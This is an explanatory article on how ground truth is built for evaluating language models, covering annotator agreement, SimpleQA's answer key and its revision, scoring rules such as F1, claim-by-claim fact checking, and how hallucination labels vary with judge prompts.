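# Ground truth for judging language models' factual accuracy and their agreement with human behaviour

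## What an evaluation compares a model with

A language model is a program that produces text, and most people know one as a chatbot. To evaluate how good a model's answers are, researchers give it a fixed set of questions or tasks and compare its output with data that they treat as right, usually called "ground truth". The data may be an answer key that a specialist wrote, labels that paid workers assigned, or a log of choices that volunteers made in an experiment, and any of these can contain mistakes.

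A benchmark is a set of tasks and ground truth that many groups use. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers use them to compare models. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which describes such evaluations as "a common measurement instrument" but says that consistent practices for making AI evaluations valid and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge".

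### From item to score

An evaluation gives the model an item, such as the question "What is the capital of Italy?", and the model produces an output, perhaps "Rome, since 1871". The evaluator then applies a comparison rule to decide whether the output matches a stored reference answer, here "Rome". The reference answers for all items make up the answer key. The score summarizes the results, most often as the share of items with a match.

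The choice of comparison rule can change a model's score. If the reference answer is "Rome", a rule that requires identical text fails "Rome, since 1871", while a rule that searches for the word "Rome" passes both that answer and "Milan, not Rome". No simple program can tell whether two differently worded sentences mean the same thing, so evaluators often use another large language model (LLM), called an LLM judge, to compare them. The final score does not show whether a mistake was the model's or the grader's. Kucharski reports in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* that the score of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, had to be raised after its run exposed errors in the automatic grading.

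### Three targets

The target of an evaluation is what the evaluator wants the score to measure, and reference data stand in for it. The target can be a fact about the world, such as which city is Italy's capital. It can also be descriptive, a record of what people say or do, or normative, the verdict that follows from a stated rule such as a platform's content policy or a theory of rational choice. These targets tend to coincide on easy questions, where an evaluator may not need to choose between them, but they can differ widely, as in a guessing game.

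In one kind of contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average pick wins a prize. The right number therefore depends on what the other players pick. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) compared several contests of this kind, including one with about 2,700 readers of the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*.

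The game-theoretic answer is 0. Two-thirds of the average cannot exceed 66.7, so no sensible player picks more than that. If everyone sees this, the winning number cannot exceed two-thirds of 66.7, or 44.4, and repeating this reasoning lowers the limit until only 0 remains. Everyone picking 0 is an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by switching alone.

The readers' most popular picks were about 33, about 22, and 0. If the others pick at random, their average is about 50 and the best pick is two-thirds of that, or 33. If the others pick 33, the best pick is 22. The actual average was 22.08, so the winning number was 14.7. The "right" number is therefore 0 if it is derived from the rule and 14.7 if it is taken from the contest's result, while a description of the readers would have to include all three popular picks. The winning number also depends on who plays. In a *Financial Times*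 contest that allowed only whole numbers, the average was 18.91 and the winner had picked 13.

A model that answers 0 gets full marks if the target is the equilibrium. As a forecast of the winning number in *Spektrum* it is off by 14.7, and as a prediction of what a reader would pick it is usually wrong. This matters in practice, because models do lean that way. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of research on how models play such games, lists an experiment in which they chose numbers nearer the equilibrium than human players had. The same outputs would look good to an evaluator who wanted rational play and poor to one who wanted a stand-in for human subjects. (The second evaluator also has to reckon with people's own inconsistency, which sets a noise ceiling: an estimate of the best score that any predictor of them could reach.)

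### Who supplies the labels

Many tasks have no existing answers, so people called annotators or raters assign each item a label or rating. Evaluators look for experts when the material requires training, as with medical scans or legal documents. For everyday judgements, they often use crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where many people do small labelling jobs for small fees.

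Annotators' labels depend on the question they are asked. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote a simple code banning three features for each of four settings: office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. One group of crowd workers reported only whether each feature was present in a picture or text, and the researchers counted any banned feature as a violation. Another group read the code and judged whether the item broke it. Each setting had 2,000 items, and 20 people in each group labelled each item.

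The two methods gave different verdicts, even though the codes depend only on the features. People who judged the code directly found fewer violations, by less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. They were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 features. Telling the people who only described the features about the context, such as that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the gap. An evaluator who wants verdicts under a rule therefore cannot safely assemble them from descriptive labels, even when the rule's logic is trivial.

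### Agreement beyond chance

Evaluators seldom have an independent way to check a label, so they ask several annotators to label the same items and measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how often different annotators give an item the same label. The raw percentage can mislead because annotators sometimes agree by chance. Suppose two annotators each mark 90 of the same 100 model answers acceptable, and they give the same label to 90 of the answers. Two people who each marked 90% of answers acceptable at random would both choose "acceptable" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them and "unacceptable" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance.

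Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It is so low because both annotators rejected only 5 of the 15 answers that at least one of them rejected. They both accepted the other 85. If each had accepted half of the answers, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

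Kappa can fall close to zero when the labels are very unbalanced. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts agreed on 92.6% of their labels, yet kappa was 0.067 because nearly every item was labelled "correct". The low kappa mostly reflects how few "incorrect" items the experts had to agree on, and is poor evidence that they were careless. Raw agreement and kappa are best read together, along with the share of items under each label.

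Agreement between annotators also depends heavily on their instructions. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. The first group, asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful, agreed 73.9% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa that handles more than two annotators) of 0.20. The second group applied detailed guidelines on hate speech and reached 93.7% and 0.78. The third group got the same question as the second but only a short definition, and agreed no better than the first. The personal question yields a descriptive target and the guidelines yield a normative one, while a short definition, judging by this experiment, yields an unclear mix of the two.

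Researchers also check LLM judges by their agreement with human labels. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*. On MT-Bench, where the labels record which of two answers people preferred, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human choice 84.9% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51. (The correction probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the 84.9% excludes comparisons that people called a tie.) Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had similar kappas on MT-Bench, at 0.49 and 0.47. On JudgeBench, where the labels mark which answer is objectively correct, Opus scored 0.88 and Llama 0.28. A judge's agreement with people's preferences is evidently a poor guide to how well it can identify correct answers.

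### Random error and shared error

Labels can be wrong even when agreement is high after the correction for chance, because two annotators who share a misconception can have a perfect kappa. Separating errors by source helps show when agreement is reassuring. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) borrows a model from survey research in which each label is the item's true value plus an error, with parts due to the item, the annotator and the moment.

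Annotators who mark claims as true, false or unverifiable can make mistakes for different reasons. A murky claim, such as that a recent study proves coffee cures depression, can lead several people to the same wrong label. The claim that vitamin D deficiency raises the risk of bone fractures is true, but an annotator without medical knowledge may mark it false every time. A tired or distracted annotator may mark "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" true on one occasion and false on the next.

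The Venus mistake is random error, which affects each label independently, so extra labels tend to cancel it. If three annotators each get 10% of yes-or-no items wrong, independently of one another, their majority vote is wrong on only 2.8%. The coffee mistake is shared error. If the three annotators get the same 10% of items wrong, their vote is also wrong on 10%, and it is unanimous on each of those items. The vitamin D mistake falls between the two, because asking someone with different training helps but asking the same annotator again does not.

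The error rates of two labellers of any kind are not enough to determine how often both are wrong on the same item. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) calculate that labellers with error rates of 10% and 5% will both be wrong on 0.5% of items if their errors are independent, and on 5% if the errors overlap fully.

Language models share many of their errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected if they
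had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors. Kim and colleagues then used a single model's answers as the answer key, repeating this with different models. The reference model inflated the scores of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It lowered the scores of stronger models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

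Combining answers from more models does not necessarily improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the 15 chose the right answer.

Running the same judge several times does not remove bias either, because a judge with consistent verdicts will mostly repeat its bias. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, almost always repeated their own verdicts but clearly favoured an answer based on whether it came first or second in the pair.

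### One right answer per item

Most benchmarks keep a single label for each item, called the gold label. Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, describe the usual procedure, in which researchers write a labelling scheme to maximise agreement, then settle the remaining disputes by hand or combine the labels statistically. This procedure assumes that each item has one correct answer, which annotators approximate. Under this assumption, disagreement is noise, and better or more numerous annotators bring the label closer to the truth. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts that the assumption is sound for questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?" or "Does this image contain a bird?"

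Basile and colleagues object that many language tasks do not have a single correct answer. People bring different values to a question such as whether a post is hateful, sentences can be ambiguous, and the same person may answer differently on another day. Annotators disagree even on tasks that look objective, such as tagging words as nouns or verbs. In one of Plank's examples, somebody asks "Everything ok?" and hears "I'm just mad at my agent." Careful readers can disagree about whether that means yes or no without any of them making a mistake.

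Forcing a single label on such items can produce odd results. Kucharski looked at GoEmotions, a set of 58,000 Reddit comments that people tagged with emotions from a list of 28 categories. For the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" five annotators gave five different answers: excitement and joy, approval and relief, admiration, gratitude, and approval and desire. The final dataset kept any emotion that at least two people had chosen, so the comment was labelled "approval", which three of the five had not picked. A model trained on these consensus labels matched them better than 87% of the annotators did. In Kucharski's view, the model had at best learned the researchers' rule for combining labels. That seems right, because a model can hardly beat most people at reading emotions when people's readings are the only evidence of what the emotions are.

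Still, disagreement alone does not refute the assumption. The annotator who disagrees with the experts by marking the vitamin D claim false is mistaken, and recording the dispute as a difference of perspective would make a benchmark worse. Chew and colleagues offer one version of their model in which all annotators aim at a shared truth and another in which each has their own, along with a way to check which version suits a given dataset better. Some researchers prefer to drop the disputed items and score models only on the rest. Basile and colleagues reject this because it throws away information and makes the task look easier than it is.

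When people disagree about how to label items, an evaluator can write a rule detailed enough that most annotators reach the same verdict, as Röttger and colleagues did. Each item then has a right answer, but only under the rule the evaluator chose. Alternatively, the evaluator can replace the single label with the human judgement distribution, which is the share of people who give each possible answer.

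## How answer keys for factual questions are made

Answer keys should be easy to make for factual questions, since an evaluator can choose questions whose answers annotators won't dispute. OpenAI tried this in 2024 with SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Models answer from memory, without searching the web. Google rebuilt the benchmark a year later and recorded how each fix changed a model's score, so SimpleQA shows unusually clearly what goes into an answer key.

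### Two trainers, then a third

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules for a set of questions that OpenAI hired annotators to write. Each question had to have a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time, and the annotator had to link to a web page that supported the answer. For example, an annotator could ask in which city Barack and Michelle Obama met, but not where they met, because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both correct. Questions about a television series usually had to name a season, because details such as a character's partner can change between seasons.

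The questions also had to be hard. The trainer saw four answers from OpenAI's own models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. The Decoder (2024), a news site, missed this at first and later apologised for reading low SimpleQA scores as a sign of the models' overall ability. Selecting for difficulty also lets in faulty questions, which someone has to remove afterwards. If a trainer's reference answer was wrong, a model that answered correctly would look wrong, and the question would pass as hard.

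At OpenAI, a second trainer answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer. OpenAI dropped the question if the two answers differed, or if the second trainer thought the question had several answers or one that might change. It also required the trainers' sources to come from at least two different websites.

OpenAI then tested the finished key by giving 1,000 random questions to a third trainer. ChatGPT compared the third trainer's answers with the key and marked 94.4% of them correct. Wei and colleagues read the other 56 and found that ChatGPT had graded 15 of them wrongly. The third trainer had made mistakes in another 13, giving an incomplete answer in seven and contradicting the cited page in six. The remaining 28, or 2.8% of the sample, came from real problems with the question or its reference answer. The researchers estimated the benchmark's error rate at about 3%.

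The estimate is probably low. As Wei and colleagues note, it assumes that ChatGPT never passed an answer it should have failed. It also counts only the errors on which the third trainer disagreed with the first two. Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, and if an article has a wrong date, three trainers who consult it separately will all copy the error, as would a fourth.

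### Three grades and one score

A ChatGPT model also grades the answers of the models under test. An answer is "correct" if it contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. It is "incorrect" if it contradicts the reference answer, even with hedging. It is "not attempted" if it neither contains nor contradicts the reference answer, as with "I don't know". Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the grader on two.

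The third grade exists because a model that admits ignorance usually does less harm than one that makes up a date. To reflect this in a single number, OpenAI first calculates two percentages. "Overall correct" is the share of all questions that the model got right, and "correct given attempted" is the share it got right among those it tried to answer. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two:

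F1 = 2 × overall correct × correct given attempted / (overall correct + correct given attempted)

Suppose a model faces 100 questions, gets 40 right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 40. Its "overall correct" score is 40%, its "correct given attempted" score is 66.7% (40/60), and its F1 is 50%. Now suppose it guesses on the 40 questions it would have declined and gets 10 of them right. It has then answered all 100 questions and got 50 right, so all three scores are 50%. The two strategies tie on F1, although guessing produces 50 wrong answers rather than 20. If 12 of the guesses were right, guessing would have the higher F1, at 52%.

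Wei and colleagues acknowledge this loophole and show that a guess always raises the expected F1 if the model is at least 50% sure. The bar is in fact lower. If c, i and n are the numbers of correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the formula becomes

F1 = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

Guessing on a question that the model would have declined adds 1 to the denominator of F1 whether the guess is right or wrong, and adds 2 to the numerator if it is right. A guess therefore raises the expected F1 whenever its chance of being right is more than half the model's current F1. That threshold is 25% at an F1 of 50%, as in the example, and 15% at an F1 of 30%.

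To avoid the loophole, Wei and colleagues suggest giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −p for a wrong one. A model then does best to answer only when its chance of being right exceeds p/(1 + p), which is 50% for p = 1 and 90% for p = 9. With p = 1, the cautious model above gets 40 − 20 = 20 points and the guesser gets 50 − 50 = 0. With p = 9, none of the eight models that OpenAI tested in 2024 would have scored above zero. Wei and colleagues call the choice of p "somewhat arbitrary", but F1 also includes a penalty for wrong answers, which is just harder to see.

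A model can decline to answer at the right times only if it can estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. When Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, answers given with higher confidence were more often correct, but the models were consistently overconfident.

### How Google rebuilt the key

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the benchmark to 1,000 questions and repaired many of those they kept. After each step they recorded the F1 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's best model:

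| Step | Questions left | F1 of Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Keeping one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Removing questions with similar meaning | 2,871 | 54.4% |
| Removing questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Respecting publishers' limits on AI use | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balancing topics and answer types | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Resolving conflicting sources, non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1% |
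| Resolving conflicting sources, numeric answers | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Adding acceptable ranges to numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Removing the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6% |

The first few steps select the questions. Many questions relied on the same web page as others, so Haas and colleagues kept one question per page. They then looked for near-duplicates, first with embeddings (lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers) and then by comparing the words. The largest cluster had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, 2.7% of the benchmark. Eight questions asked for the vehicle registration codes of places in India, and seven asked in which episode of *South Park* something happens. Haas and colleagues suspect that such batches were often the work of a single trainer, because of how OpenAI rewarded trainers.

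Even if all 119 of those reference answers are correct, the benchmark has a problem, because a model that happened to learn one list of Colombian municipalities could gain nearly three points. That gain would be little evidence of its knowledge of anything else.

Google next removed 809 questions that relied on websites whose publishers use a file on the site to restrict what AI companies may collect or use. It then balanced the types of answer, since 32.8% of the original questions had asked for a date. Through all these steps, Gemini's F1 stayed between 54.0% and 55.1%.

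Haas and colleagues at Google checked each reference answer against the original web links and the answers of several models that could search the web. When the answer was not a number, they dropped questions that were ambiguous or whose sources disagreed, and corrected the key where they could. For numerical answers, they dropped questions whose sources differed from the reference answer by more than 5%. These two steps removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%.

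That is four times OpenAI's estimate of the error rate, but it is a rate of conflicts between sources, and a conflict does not prove the reference answer wrong. Also, when Google chose among similar questions, it favoured those that three leading models all got wrong, which would have raised the share of faulty questions.

OpenAI had told its grader that a number must be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer, but in the same instructions it accepted a height of 1.75 metres where the reference answer was 1.73. Google's next change was to write an acceptable range into each numeric reference answer. Counts up to about 50 generally have to match exactly, numbers up to about 10,000 can be off by roughly 1%, and larger ones by roughly 5%. For example, the reference answer for how many UN Volunteers served around the world in 2019 went from 8,282 to anything between 8,199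 and 8,365, so a model's answer of 8,333 changed from incorrect to correct.

The ranges alone raised Gemini's F1 from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions, equivalent to about 20 more right answers. On Haas and colleagues' published leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5 ranks second, only 0.4 points ahead of the company's older o3 in third. A change in the comparison rule could easily shift scores by more than that.

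Whether the ranges make the key more accurate depends on what one wants to measure. One question asks for the "exact number" of people who visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference answer is 2,111,578, and the grader must accept anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. This margin is a rule that Google chose, not a fact about the world like the number of visitors. It is reasonable for testing whether a model knows the approximate figure, but it seems inconsistent with asking for an "exact" number.

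Haas and colleagues also rewrote other instructions to the grader. They had it grade the same answers ten times, then read the answers whose grades varied most. Answers that list several candidates without settling on one were a recurring problem. OpenAI's instructions count these answers as incorrect, while Google's count them as not attempted. Google's rule reduces the penalty for them in the F1 score, because an incorrect answer adds 2 to the formula's denominator and one not attempted adds only 1.

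The repairs had made the benchmark easier, so as a last step Google removed 73 questions that leading models could all answer. This brought Gemini's F1 down to 55.6%, almost exactly its original score. The repairs had raised the score and the removal lowered it by about the same amount, so the first and last scores alone don't show the effect of either change.

### Scores since then

In September 2025, the highest F1 of any model on the new benchmark was 55.6%. By December, Google DeepMind (2025) had reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of the questions correctly. The research organisation Epoch AI runs the benchmark independently. Its page *Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists a score of 74% for that model, which dates from February 2026, and a current best score of 94%.

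Epoch AI scores models by accuracy, the share of all questions that a model gets right. Accuracy and F1 are almost the same for a model that nearly always answers, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which attempted 98.9% of the questions in Google's tests and had an accuracy of 55.3%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5%, and its accuracy of 19.2% was well below its F1 of 28.3%.

*SimpleQA Verified*, Epoch AI's description of its method, shows how much models differ in how often they decline to answer. Given only the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Since August 2026, Epoch AI has added a note to each question saying that this is a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. Among the models it retested, the note reduced the average share of questions declined from 15% to less than 1%. The new scores compare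 more fairly what models can recall, but they no longer show whether a model declines to answer when it does not know, which is what OpenAI built the benchmark to measure.

A model that scores 94% misses only 60 of the 1,000 questions, so a couple of dozen wrong reference answers would account for much of its remaining error. Haas and colleagues did not repeat OpenAI's third-trainer test on the cleaned key. They report that models with web search got nearly every question right, but this is weaker evidence that the key is sound because models with web search had also helped decide which questions to drop. Some of the agreement therefore came from how the questions were selected.

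High scores can also come from contamination, meaning that a benchmark's questions and answers were in the model's training data. A contaminated model may have memorised the answer key, including its mistakes. Epoch AI suspects contamination in Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct.

### What such a key takes for granted

A key like this works if each question has one answer that stays the same, the sources can be trusted, and everyone understands the question the same way. OpenAI had rules or checks for all of these conditions, but some bad questions still got through.

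John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition in Vancouver in both 2014 and 2015, so a question about the year has two right answers. If the key lists only one, a model that gives the other is marked wrong. Another kind of question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying whether to drive or fly. An evaluator can fix the first problem by adding the missing year to the key, but the second requires rewording the question, because accepting both distances would reward a model that gave the one the writer didn't mean.

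Conflicts between sources are harder to resolve. Wei and colleagues found that Wikipedia and the History Channel's website give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. A careful trainer might accept either source, and counting how many other websites support each date would not help much, since websites copy from one another. The naval records might settle the question, but few evaluators will check them for one question in 4,326. Dropping the question, as Google did with such conflicts, takes little work and keeps a doubtful answer out of the key, but it also means that the benchmark never tests models on the questions whose answers are hardest to look up. Basile and colleagues had made much the same complaint about dropping items on which annotators disagree.

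Haas and colleagues found that several of the links given to support SimpleQA's answers were dead or irrelevant, including one to an NFT, a kind of digital collectible. They also found reference answers that did not fit their questions, such as a full date where the question asked only for the month and year.

Designers mostly try to avoid questions whose answers change over time. OpenAI restricted SimpleQA to questions that people could answer by the end of 2023 and whose answers should stay fixed. *Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists "static" among its benchmark's five main properties. But OpenAI's instructions to its grader illustrate the rule for numbers with a changing fact, the number of citations of "the Transformer Paper" (the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind most of today's language models), and give the answer as 120k. Google's version of the instructions,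 from September 2025, still has 120k and adds an acceptable range of 118k to 122k. Researchers had kept citing the paper, so a model that gave the current figure would be marked wrong.

An answer in an answer key can become wrong when the facts change, and the models with the most recent information are then the first to lose points. A benchmark of fast-changing knowledge, such as FreshQA, therefore needs someone to keep updating its key.

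### Checking long answers claim by claim

People often ask chatbots for long answers, and a request like "Tell me about Marie Curie" has no single right answer that a key could store. Wei and colleagues leave open whether models that do well on short questions also get their facts right in long answers. A common way to check a long answer is to break it into small claims and compare each one with a source. Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced an influential version of this method in *FActScore* (2023), which tested models on biographies using Wikipedia as the source.

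The method starts by asking the tested model for a person's biography. A human or a language model splits the biography into "atomic" claims, each with a single piece of information, and checks whether Wikipedia supports each one. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the biographies that the tested model did not decline to write. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58%.

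Suppose a model writes about a little-known architect, "She was born in Leeds in 1931, designed the town library and played the cello." The sentence makes four claims, about her birthplace, her birth year, the library and the cello. If the Wikipedia article confirms Leeds and the library, gives her birth year as 1932 and does not mention the cello, it supports two of the four claims, so the score is 50%.

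If Wikipedia has the year wrong and the architect did play the cello, every claim in the biography is true, but the score is still 50%. Copying the false year from Wikipedia would have raised it to 75%. The method rewards agreement with the source, so a true claim that the source omits lowers the score as much as a false one. This matters most for obscure people, about whom Wikipedia has the least information.

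The score also depends on how finely one splits the answer. Suppose that a biography has three supported claims and also attributes to its subject a prize, won in Paris in 1998, that never existed. If the prize counts as one claim the score is 75%, but if the prize, the place and the year count as three it is 50%. And because the score includes only what the model wrote, a biography that consists of a single safe claim gets 100%. (SimpleQA's overall correct guards against the same trick with short questions, because it counts the ones that a model skips.)

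An evaluator can search the whole web instead of only Wikipedia. This would turn up support for more of the true claims, perhaps including the one about the architect's cello, but also more pages that contradict each other, as with Nixon's retirement. If Wikipedia remains the only source, the score measures whether Wikipedia supports what the model wrote, which is called reference faithfulness, and some true statements will fail. A separate verdict for claims that Wikipedia doesn't address would at least distinguish the claim about the cello from the one about the invented prize.

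## How a comparison becomes a "hallucination" label

People usually say a language model hallucinates when it states something false or made up. Companies and researchers report hallucination rates, so evaluators need a rule for which answers count as hallucinations. These rules differ on whether an answer has to be false, whether it has to sound confident, and what it should be compared with.

### What counts as a hallucination

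*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination by what the model had access to. An output is an "intrinsic" hallucination if it is inconsistent with the input, such as a document to summarise, and an "extrinsic" one if it is inconsistent with the training data. The paper treats truth separately, as "factuality". Suppose a model's training data end before the 2024 Olympics in Paris, and it names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Games. The answer is false, but it is not a hallucination by this definition because it agrees with the training data. *HalluLens* similarly classifies TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, as mainly a test of factuality, because a model that repeats a common myth has learned it from people. Conversely, a summary can be true and still contain a hallucination if it adds a fact that the document doesn't mention.

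Bang and colleagues prefer this definition because the truth can change or be disputed, while a given model's training data are fixed. But outsiders cannot search most models' training data. HalluLens instead uses short questions that a language model wrote from Wikipedia articles, on the assumption that the tested models trained on Wikipedia, and counts every wrong answer as a hallucination. In practice this is another comparison with an answer key, and 2.8% of the reference answers in a sample the researchers checked were wrong. A model that picked up a wrong date from another website in its training data would be marked as hallucinating, although the definition does not support that label.

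HalluLens calculates the hallucination rate only over the questions that a model tries to answer. On the short questions, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a lower rate than OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 26.8% compared with 45.2%. But Llama declined 56.8% of the questions, while GPT-4o declined only 4.1%, and Llama got fewer of all the questions right, at 31.6% compared with 52.6%.

The labels in *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) also depend on how confident the model sounds. The benchmark has 827 questions in Arabic, and people labelled the answers of 17 models. A wrong answer is a hallucination if the model presents it as fact, but only an "error" if the model expresses doubt. A model could therefore lower its hallucination rate just by hedging more. SimpleQA's grader, by contrast, marks a wrong answer as incorrect even if the model hedges. HalluScore's distinction is also hard to apply, since the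 annotators' instructions don't count cautious answers as hallucinations but do count answers with phrases like "many people believe".

HalluScore has a second category, "faithfulness hallucination", for answers that misinterpret the question. The models receive no source document to be faithful to. If the main answer is right but a side detail is wrong, the annotators label the answer "no hallucination" and record the detail separately as a partial hallucination.

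### Two criteria for one label

Many hallucination labels come from questions with short reference answers, where an evaluator has to decide how to judge everything else the model wrote. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines two criteria that evaluators often confuse. Reference faithfulness requires the reference to support everything in the answer, and factual correctness requires the answer to contain nothing false.

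Let a be the model's answer, R the set of reference answers, and c a single claim in a. "R ⊨ c" means that the reference gives enough evidence for the claim, "R ⊭ c" that it does not, and "R ⊨ ¬c" that it contradicts the claim. In both formulas, 1 stands for a hallucination:

y_faith(a, R) = 1 if a contains a claim c with R ⊭ c, and 0 otherwise

y_fact(a, R) = 1 if a contains a claim c with R ⊨ ¬c, or a claim c that is verifiable but not true, and 0 otherwise

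"Verifiable" here means specific enough to check, such as a name, date or number. The formulas differ because a reference can fail to support a claim without contradicting it. Valjakka and colleagues work through four cases, which look like this for the question "What is the capital of Italy?" with the reference answer "Rome":

| Answer | Case | Hallucination under faithfulness? | Hallucination under correctness? |
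|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | Right answer alone | No | No |
| Rome, since 1887 | Right answer, false detail | Yes | Yes |
| Milan | Wrong answer | Yes | Yes |
| Rome, since 1871 | Right answer, true detail | Yes | No |

Among these examples, the two criteria give different labels only for the last, where the answer adds a true detail that the reference lacks. Such answers are common because chatbots rarely reply in one word. By their formulas, the criteria also differ on additions too vague to check, such as "Rome, a city like no other". Unlike both criteria, HalluScore's annotators would count the second row as only a partial hallucination, because the main answer is right and the error is in the year.

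Both formulas count a claim that contradicts the reference as a hallucination, even when the claim is true and the reference is wrong.

### Seven judges and two prompts

Hallucination labels matter most to people who build detectors, which are programs that flag probable hallucinations without seeing a reference answer. A detector might ask a model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which the best detector for Arabic answers had an AUC of 0.77 on new questions, meaning that it would rate a randomly chosen hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one 77% of the time. An AUC depends on which answers are labelled as hallucinated, and many detector tests get their labels by automatically comparing answers with an answer key.

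Valjakka and colleagues tested the labels. They drew 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts) and TruthfulQA. Three small models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered each question, which gave 900 answers. A human annotator labelled them all for factual correctness, starting from the reference answer and checking other sources, such as Wikipedia, if the reference did not settle a claim. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271, for a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.81.

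Seven LLM judges then labelled the same answers under different prompts. The faithfulness prompt told them to flag any claim that the reference contradicted or did not support, and to use no outside knowledge. The correctness prompt told them to flag only contradictions and false specific details, and not to treat a claim's absence from the reference as a contradiction.

The differences were largest on Mistral's answers, of which the first annotator had labelled 153 as hallucinations and 147 as sound. In the table, a false alarm is a sound answer that the judge flagged, and a miss is a hallucination that it passed:

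| Judge | Kappa, faithfulness prompt | False alarms / misses | Kappa, correctness prompt | False alarms / misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02 | 144 / 0 | 0.62 | 40 / 17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19 | 117 / 2 | 0.63 | 32 / 24 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39 | 72 / 19 | 0.60 | 23 / 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69 | 28 / 18 | 0.71 | 24 / 20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.38 | 60 / 33 | 0.50 | 15 / 61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21 | 89 / 28 | 0.43 | 34 / 52 |
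| Llama-3-8B | 0.28 | 65 / 43 | 0.22 | 2 / 117 |

Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of the 300 answers. It agreed with the annotator on 52% of the 300, but a judge that flagged 99% of the answers at random would agree on 51%, so kappa is close to zero. A detector test that used these labels would have almost no answers labelled sound. With the correctness prompt, GPT-5.4 reached a kappa of 0.62 on the same answers.

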